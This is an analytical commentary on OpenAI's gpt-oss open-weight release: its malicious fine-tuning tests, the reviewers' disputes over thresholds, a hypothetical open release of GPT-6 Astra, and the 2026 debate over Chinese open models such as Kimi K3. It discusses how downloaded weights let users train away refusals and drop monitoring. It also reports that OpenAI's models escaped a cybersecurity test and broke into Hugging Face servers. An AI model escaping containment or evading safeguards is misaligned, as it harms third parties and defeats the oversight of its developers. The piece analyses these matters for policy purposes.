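OpenAI tested maliciously modified versions of gpt-oss, as it had advised in 2024, and quoted that advice in the model card. This went further than other recent open releases, which, according to Wallace and colleagues, reported how often the model as released refuses unsafe requests.

OpenAI had also said in 2024 that the release of a dangerous open model might have to wait until society had better defences, but it concluded that gpt-oss was not dangerous enough for this to apply. The company left further safeguards to the developers who build on gpt-oss, and offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new safety problems.

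Instructions to the model are a somewhat weaker safeguard for those developers than for OpenAI, because gpt-oss lets users override them more often than o4-mini does. Developers can fine-tune gpt-oss to resist these attempts better, but few small companies are likely to do that as well as OpenAI.

OpenAI also tried to build some protection into the weights by filtering hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halving the amount of some biology-related text. However, Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose biology data had not been cut in the same way, and concluded that the cut had made little difference.

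### What outside reviewers wanted

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, to review its method. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. It added training data on lab errors, for example, and built the test on unpublished procedures. It turned down three urgent requests:

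- One was to let the model make several attempts and pick the best one in every test. OpenAI had done this in part and expected little more from it.
- Another was to stop using the test on published lab procedures to decide whether a model is High, because it covers real-world problems imperfectly. OpenAI thought that dropping it would leave a major gap.
- The third was to measure how far an open model could fill in where closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models already answer most of its test questions, which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, so the exercise would reveal little.

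The most important disagreement was about the threshold for rating a model High. METR (2025) asked OpenAI for clear criteria. The model card lists this recommendation as implemented, but METR considered it only partly addressed. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but didn't reveal what they were or how it had chosen them.

METR noted that o3 had beaten the experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all but the one on fixing errors in published lab procedures. The model also scored below the experts on the new test, which used unpublished procedures. The claim that o3 and a slightly weaker model are both below OpenAI's High threshold therefore depends heavily on how much weight OpenAI gives to fixing lab errors. That weighting is defensible, but outsiders cannot check it.

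The review was also narrow. The reviewers initially saw results for a fine-tuned o4-mini, not gpt-oss, and could suggest only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. OpenAI did not ask METR whether it should release the weights. OpenAI also excluded attackers with more resources than it had assumed, such as people who obtain a model that a biology start-up has heavily retrained and published. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR removed a reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, but said its conclusions had not changed.

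### How well does the reasoning hold up?

Developers who judge each new model by comparing it with existing open models can approve a series of small increases in risk that add up to a large one. Suppose a score of 60 on some test marks real danger and the best open model scores 50. If five developers each release a model two points better than the last, each release adds little, but the fifth model reaches 60.

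The strongest open models available for comparison changed while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. SecureBio compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with DeepSeek's model, then the strongest open model available, and found that gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the process, which made gpt-oss look like a smaller step than it would have a few weeks earlier. OpenAI added both to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art.

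Wallace and colleagues anticipated this objection. They wrote that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could reach High or Critical without any clear jump. OpenAI did apply an absolute test to gpt-oss in addition to the comparison. But this answer depends on the threshold being sound, so METR's complaint still applies.

The other weakness is that test results can become outdated. OpenAI's framework treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use models. OpenAI promises to reassess as methods improve. If a reassessment is worrying, OpenAI can add restrictions to a model behind an API, but for gpt-oss it could only issue a warning.

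The cybersecurity results are the most likely to become outdated. Many of the model's failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple software around the model. Better software could fix some of these failures, and the researchers cited work in which it had helped other models.

OpenAI's best defense of its decision is that it gave its simulated attacker advantages few real attackers have, including OpenAI's own training system. In cybersecurity, the extra methods it tried raised scores by no more than four percentage points. An attacker with better tools in 2026 can also use them on newer open models, which makes gpt-oss itself less important.

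Little independent evidence exists to confirm or refute OpenAI's judgment. In a November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) listed gpt-oss-120b among the models whose capabilities it had evaluated. But testing the released model cannot show what a hostile fine-tuner could do with it, and OpenAI kept its fine-tuned versions private. Checking OpenAI's central result therefore requires repeating the fine-tuning, which the open weights make possible.

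### What if the model were GPT-6 Astra?

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra through its own services. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that it was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that experts had watched the model find previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks.

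Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the revision, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified them. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework again. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, then judged them sufficient.

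Now suppose OpenAI wanted to publish Astra's weights. Its 2024 rule would first require a risk assessment, assuming a flagship model costs enough to qualify. The assessment has already put Astra at Critical, so OpenAI would need protections in place before release. Most of the ones it relies on would not survive a download:

| Protection for Astra | What a download would do to it |
|---|---|
| Training to refuse harmful requests, which worked in 91.5% of tests designed to get around it | It would come with the weights, but users could train it away |
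| Automatic checks for cyber abuse | Users could run the model without them |
| Stricter limits on high-risk accounts | There would be no accounts to limit |
| Advanced cyber abilities reserved for approved testers and defenders | Everyone would have them |
| Monitoring that stops the model from taking unauthorised actions | It would work only if users set up their own |

Applying the gpt-oss test would lead to the same answer with less effort, because Astra is already past High and OpenAI would not need to fine-tune it maliciously to learn whether it could reach that level. Comparing Astra with other open models would help only if one of them were about as capable.

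Even then, OpenAI's framework would be an obstacle to publishing Astra's weights. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. If that developer had published its model's weights, it is hard to see how OpenAI could publish Astra's and still be more protective.

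The remaining option, which OpenAI described in 2024, is to strengthen society's defences first. OpenAI has begun to give defenders access to Astra's advanced abilities so they can find and fix flaws. But fixing the flaws Astra has found so far does not protect against others it could find later, and neither the 2025 framework nor the 2024 comment includes a test for when defenders have done enough.

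## Did gpt-oss counter Chinese open models, and what has OpenAI said since?

gpt-oss probably did little to counter Chinese open models. In July 2026, eleven months after OpenAI released it, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on a large marketplace for developers, and a Beijing start-up announced one that came close to the best American models. OpenAI kept its own leading models closed. When the White House considered restricting Chinese models that month, OpenAI publicly defended open weights, but journalists reported that it was privately lobbying against the Chinese models.

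### Who uses gpt-oss?

OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can buy access to hundreds of models. In mid-July 2026, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, its five most used models by weekly tokens were all Chinese and open-weight. They came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. Two other Chinese model families, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi, did not make the top five, which gives some idea of how many Chinese developers were competing for these customers.

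This figure is somewhat unfair to gpt-oss. OpenRouter counts only the text that passes through its service, and OpenAI built gpt-oss partly for people who would run it on their own machines. The count also misses companies that buy from a cloud provider, and it favours models that write at length. Download counts would capture some private use, but they may also include people who download a model out of curiosity or fetch the same file every night. Counting derivative models, the versions that other people have fine-tuned, has a similar problem, because many of them may have no users.

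None of these measures covers governments, whose choices mattered most to OpenAI's argument that open models would win over "swing states". If a ministry adopted gpt-oss through OpenAI for Countries after seriously considering Qwen, that would be better evidence for the argument than any token count.

Some American companies have built on Chinese models instead. In August 2026 the legal-technology start-up Harvey announced Tenet, which it made by training Kimi K3, the newest model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on legal data. Benzinga's *David Sacks Says Restricting Open Models Won’t Stop China From Building* (2026) reported that Sacks, an AI investor who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, praised Tenet as American innovation. OpenAI had argued that the country supplying the base model gains influence over those who build on it, but Sacks thinks the American company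 doing the building gets most of the benefit. If he's right, it matters less that Harvey did not choose gpt-oss.

The strongest open models were also Chinese. In July, Nathan Lambert ranked AI developers by their best model in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* and put Moonshot third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Z.ai came fifth with GLM 5.2, another open-weight model. OpenAI's ranking was based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it offers only through its own services.

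gpt-oss was never going to compete at that level. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b, so a hospital with one data-centre chip can run gpt-oss-120b but not K3. Lambert's ranking doesn't cover small models, where gpt-oss has a better chance. It is also possible that Chinese models would have done even better without it.

OpenAI has not followed gpt-oss with a more powerful open model. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of gpt-oss models fine-tuned to check content against rules a developer writes, such as a forum's policy on harassment. Between 22 September and 4 November 2026, OpenAI announced products including several versions of GPT-6 and an image generator, but no open-weight model.

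gpt-oss still has its uses. In OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, published in August 2026, the company tested its new chip by running gpt-oss-120b. Other chipmakers can run the same model and compare results, which they could not do with GPT-6.

Other American companies have put more effort into large open models. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, in July, and Nvidia was expanding its Nemotron family. Lambert thought Inkling was strong but not in the same class as K3.

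### Kimi K3

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), but Moonshot said it still trailed both overall. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that within days Moonshot had so many customers that it stopped taking new subscriptions.

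Estimates of how far open models still trailed closed ones varied. Lambert thought the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to 3–5. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that K3 was about six months behind and warned that its benchmark scores probably overstated its abilities. He also cited UK AI Security Institute estimates that earlier open models were 4–7 months behind on cybersecurity tasks, compared with 6–10 months the year before.

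On 17 July, Sacks argued that the United States was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and a push for federal approval of new models, while the rest of the world would ignore its rules (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026).

### Dean Ball's post

The same day, Dean Ball posted six observations about K3 on X. Ball had helped write the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan and had since joined OpenAI as head of strategic futures. He called K3 "a very good model", roughly equal to the best public models of early 2026, and did not think distillation could explain its performance. He thought it made the world a bit more dangerous, but not noticeably so, and that he might be fine with models at this level of risk being open. Three of his other claims caused an uproar:

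- Open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist", because they discourage investment in AI.
- One probable outcome of a world where they dominate is "full AI communism", in which the state provides AI as a public good.
- The Trump administration would eventually decide that its best strategy was to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open models.

To support the third claim, Ball imagined a Federal Reserve bulletin about possible back doors in Chinese models. He said the bulletin "needn't be that well justified" and would lead banks and other regulated companies to avoid the models. He thought the government would probably avoid frightening the big cloud companies, because doing so would push start-ups to less reputable hosts.

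Many readers took this as a proposal. One news report was headlined *OpenAI Executive Demands Barriers for Chinese Model Kimi K3*, and Sacks asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from competition. Ball replied that he was not recommending "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI", according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026).

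The text mostly supports Ball. He framed his comments as a forecast, writing "I would guess" and "I'd assume they will do some version of this". But he also called the approach the administration's "best strategy" and described a "happy middle ground", so it's understandable that people read it as approval, particularly since his employer competes with Moonshot.

Ball also said that several departments, including the Pentagon, had already blocked their staff from using Chinese AI. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called Ball the AI industry's "village idiot" and replied that Congress had restricted only some uses of DeepSeek and allowed waivers.

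The post was not OpenAI policy. Boaz Barak, another OpenAI employee, said the company does not tell its staff what to write and often has no agreed view. Still, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* says OpenAI hired Ball to build a team to shape its frontier AI policy, so his opinions are more relevant to its future position than most employees' opinions.

### Do open models slow down AI?

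According to cloudmagazin (2026), Ball's investment argument separates adoption, or how quickly people get access to capable AI, from development, or how quickly the best models improve. He thinks open models do little harm to adoption but slow development because they reduce what a company can earn from being ahead.

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a new model and earns $1.5 billion a month from it until someone releases a free equivalent, after which it earns nothing. If the free model arrives after nine months, the company earns $13.5 billion and makes a profit. If it arrives after four months, the company earns $6 billion and loses money. Investors who expect the second outcome will not fund the next model.

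Lambert agreed with Ball about the economics. He added that closed developers would have smaller profits to reinvest and would find it harder to raise money, because investors would value them less. But he thought this was good for society, because slower progress would leave more time to deal with new capabilities, and cheap models that businesses can customise would spread the benefits and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He doubted this would stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies.

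Stout (2026) challenged the economics themselves in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, published on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market. Linux copied many functions of Windows and macOS for free, and the money moved to other products as companies built Android and much of the cloud business on top of it. Stout also argued that free models are little threat if customers still pay for the best ones, and that if customers stop paying, they have decided the best models aren't worth the price.

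This last argument overlooks that customers might value a new model highly and still pay too little for it in four months to cover its cost. Similarly, governments grant patents because a drug can be worth far more than it cost to develop and still lose money if competitors can copy it immediately.

The Linux example is better because it shows that companies will pay for free technology that helps them sell something else. Nvidia has an obvious reason to do this, since every open model needs chips to run on. But Linux's contributors could split the work into small pieces, whereas someone has to pay for a large training run before there is any model to share. Mowshowitz doubted that Google's Android approach could support current AI spending. I would only say that Ball has identified a real drawback of strong open models, but neither he nor Stout showed how large it is.

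"AI communism" follows from the same reasoning. If no company can recover the cost of training, the state may have to pay. Ball said that when he was in government, self-described accelerationists lobbied him for a federal data centre, costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where start-ups could train models to give away. Stout objected that private companies often supply public goods, including open-source software. Lambert thought the comparison was inaccurate and that using the word "communism" without explaining it had caused much of the backlash.

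### OpenAI's public position

Open weights do not seem to have been a priority for OpenAI in Washington before K3. On 3 June 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a public policy agenda covering frontier safety, young people, education, jobs, deepfakes and data centres. In it, OpenAI asked Congress to make the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate the most capable models. The agenda did not mention open weights, but OpenAI described it as not exhaustive, so the omission doesn't show that the company had changed its mind.

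On 22 July, an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026) that the progress of Chinese open models was "not an argument against openness". The spokesperson said it showed the need for a national framework that would let the government evaluate new models quickly and get powerful tools to people defending computer systems. OpenAI did not explain how such a framework would treat open weights. It would be particularly hard to apply to Moonshot, which can publish a model from Beijing without US approval.

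The next day OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists in New York that "having more models is a good thing" and that OpenAI believed in access. Forlini (2026) reported in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that he made clear he did not support a ban on Chinese models, without saying so outright.

OpenAI's reported lobbying was less favorable to open models. Palazzolo and Efrati wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* that the two rivals were raising alarms about Chinese open models and pushing for reviews that would also cover competitors such as Meta. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported that both were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese models. If so, OpenAI was seeking restrictions that its president would not publicly endorse.

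### The open letter

On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter defending open weights. Nvidia's copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face and Nvidia, but not OpenAI. OpenAI had signed by 28 July and is listed in Microsoft's copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

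The letter acknowledges that open weights carry risks and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues against banning them, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and outsiders can find and fix weaknesses in open models. It adds that relying only on closed models would leave the world dependent on a few companies whose systems can fail or be hacked.

Shortly before the letter, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a cybersecurity test and broken into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This supports the letter's claim that closed models are not automatically safe. It does not show that open models are safer, since anyone with the weights of a similar model could run it without any containment.

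The letter defends distillation as a common way to improve and test models. It says unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models are a separate problem that calls for targeted legal and commercial measures. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) found the support for distillation surprising. OpenAI has long complained about distillation by competitors, but it could still sign because the letter doesn't say whether breaking a developer's terms of service counts as unlawful.

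The letter is also compatible with most of what OpenAI asked for in March 2025, such as testing foreign models for back doors and limiting risky ones in some data centres abroad. It never mentions China and opposes only "premature restrictions", so a signatory could still support restricting a model after it failed a security test. The letter would be much harder to reconcile with a broad ban on Chinese models, or with the poorly justified warnings that Ball described.

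OpenAI also signed a request that policymakers expand start-ups' access to computing power and invest in shared datasets and tools. These measures are a much milder form of the public funding that Ball had ridiculed a week earlier.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). He preferred stricter chip export controls, action against distillation and compulsory safety tests for both open and closed models. He did not accept the letter's claims that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers", and he thought the opposite was at least as likely.

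The letter is a little more careful than Amodei suggested, since it says openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. But he was right to question the argument about defenders. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a hospital has to learn about it, get a fix and install it on every affected machine. Mowshowitz quoted early testers who reported that K3 had no safeguards against misuse in biology or cybersecurity, though some also found it surprisingly weak at finding security flaws. He put the chance that people would regret K3's release at about 10%.

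### What Washington did

In 2025, before K3, administration officials discussed putting several Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them, and making cloud companies liable for security breaches involving Chinese models they hosted. Others in the administration, who did not want regulation to stifle innovation, blocked these ideas.

On 22 July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale and used restricted Nvidia servers through Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table". Beijing warned that it would retaliate against penalties on Chinese AI companies.

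The administration was accusing Chinese companies of theft while still backing open models, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported on 24 July. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, again citing the New York Times, said officials had weighed sanctions and trade bans but backed off for the time being after Silicon Valley objected. It also reported that the White House preferred banning particular models to a blanket ban.

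The government's main new safety process was voluntary. An executive order of 2 June lets the government review powerful models for up to 30 days before release, and on 3 August the administration said it had finished the framework for these reviews but did not publish it, according to Fortune (2026). Moonshot had not submitted K3 for review. In June the government had been tougher on an American company, Anthropic, briefly imposing export controls that led the company to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

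Stout pointed out that the law makes a stricter policy difficult. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would limit what Americans could export to it, but would not stop them from downloading K3. A ban under emergency economic powers would conflict with an exemption for informational materials, which courts relied on when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. The government has more power over services and purchases, so it could restrict cloud hosting or tell its contractors not to use Chinese models. Ball's forecast is fairly plausible because a warning to banks would not require banning the model file.
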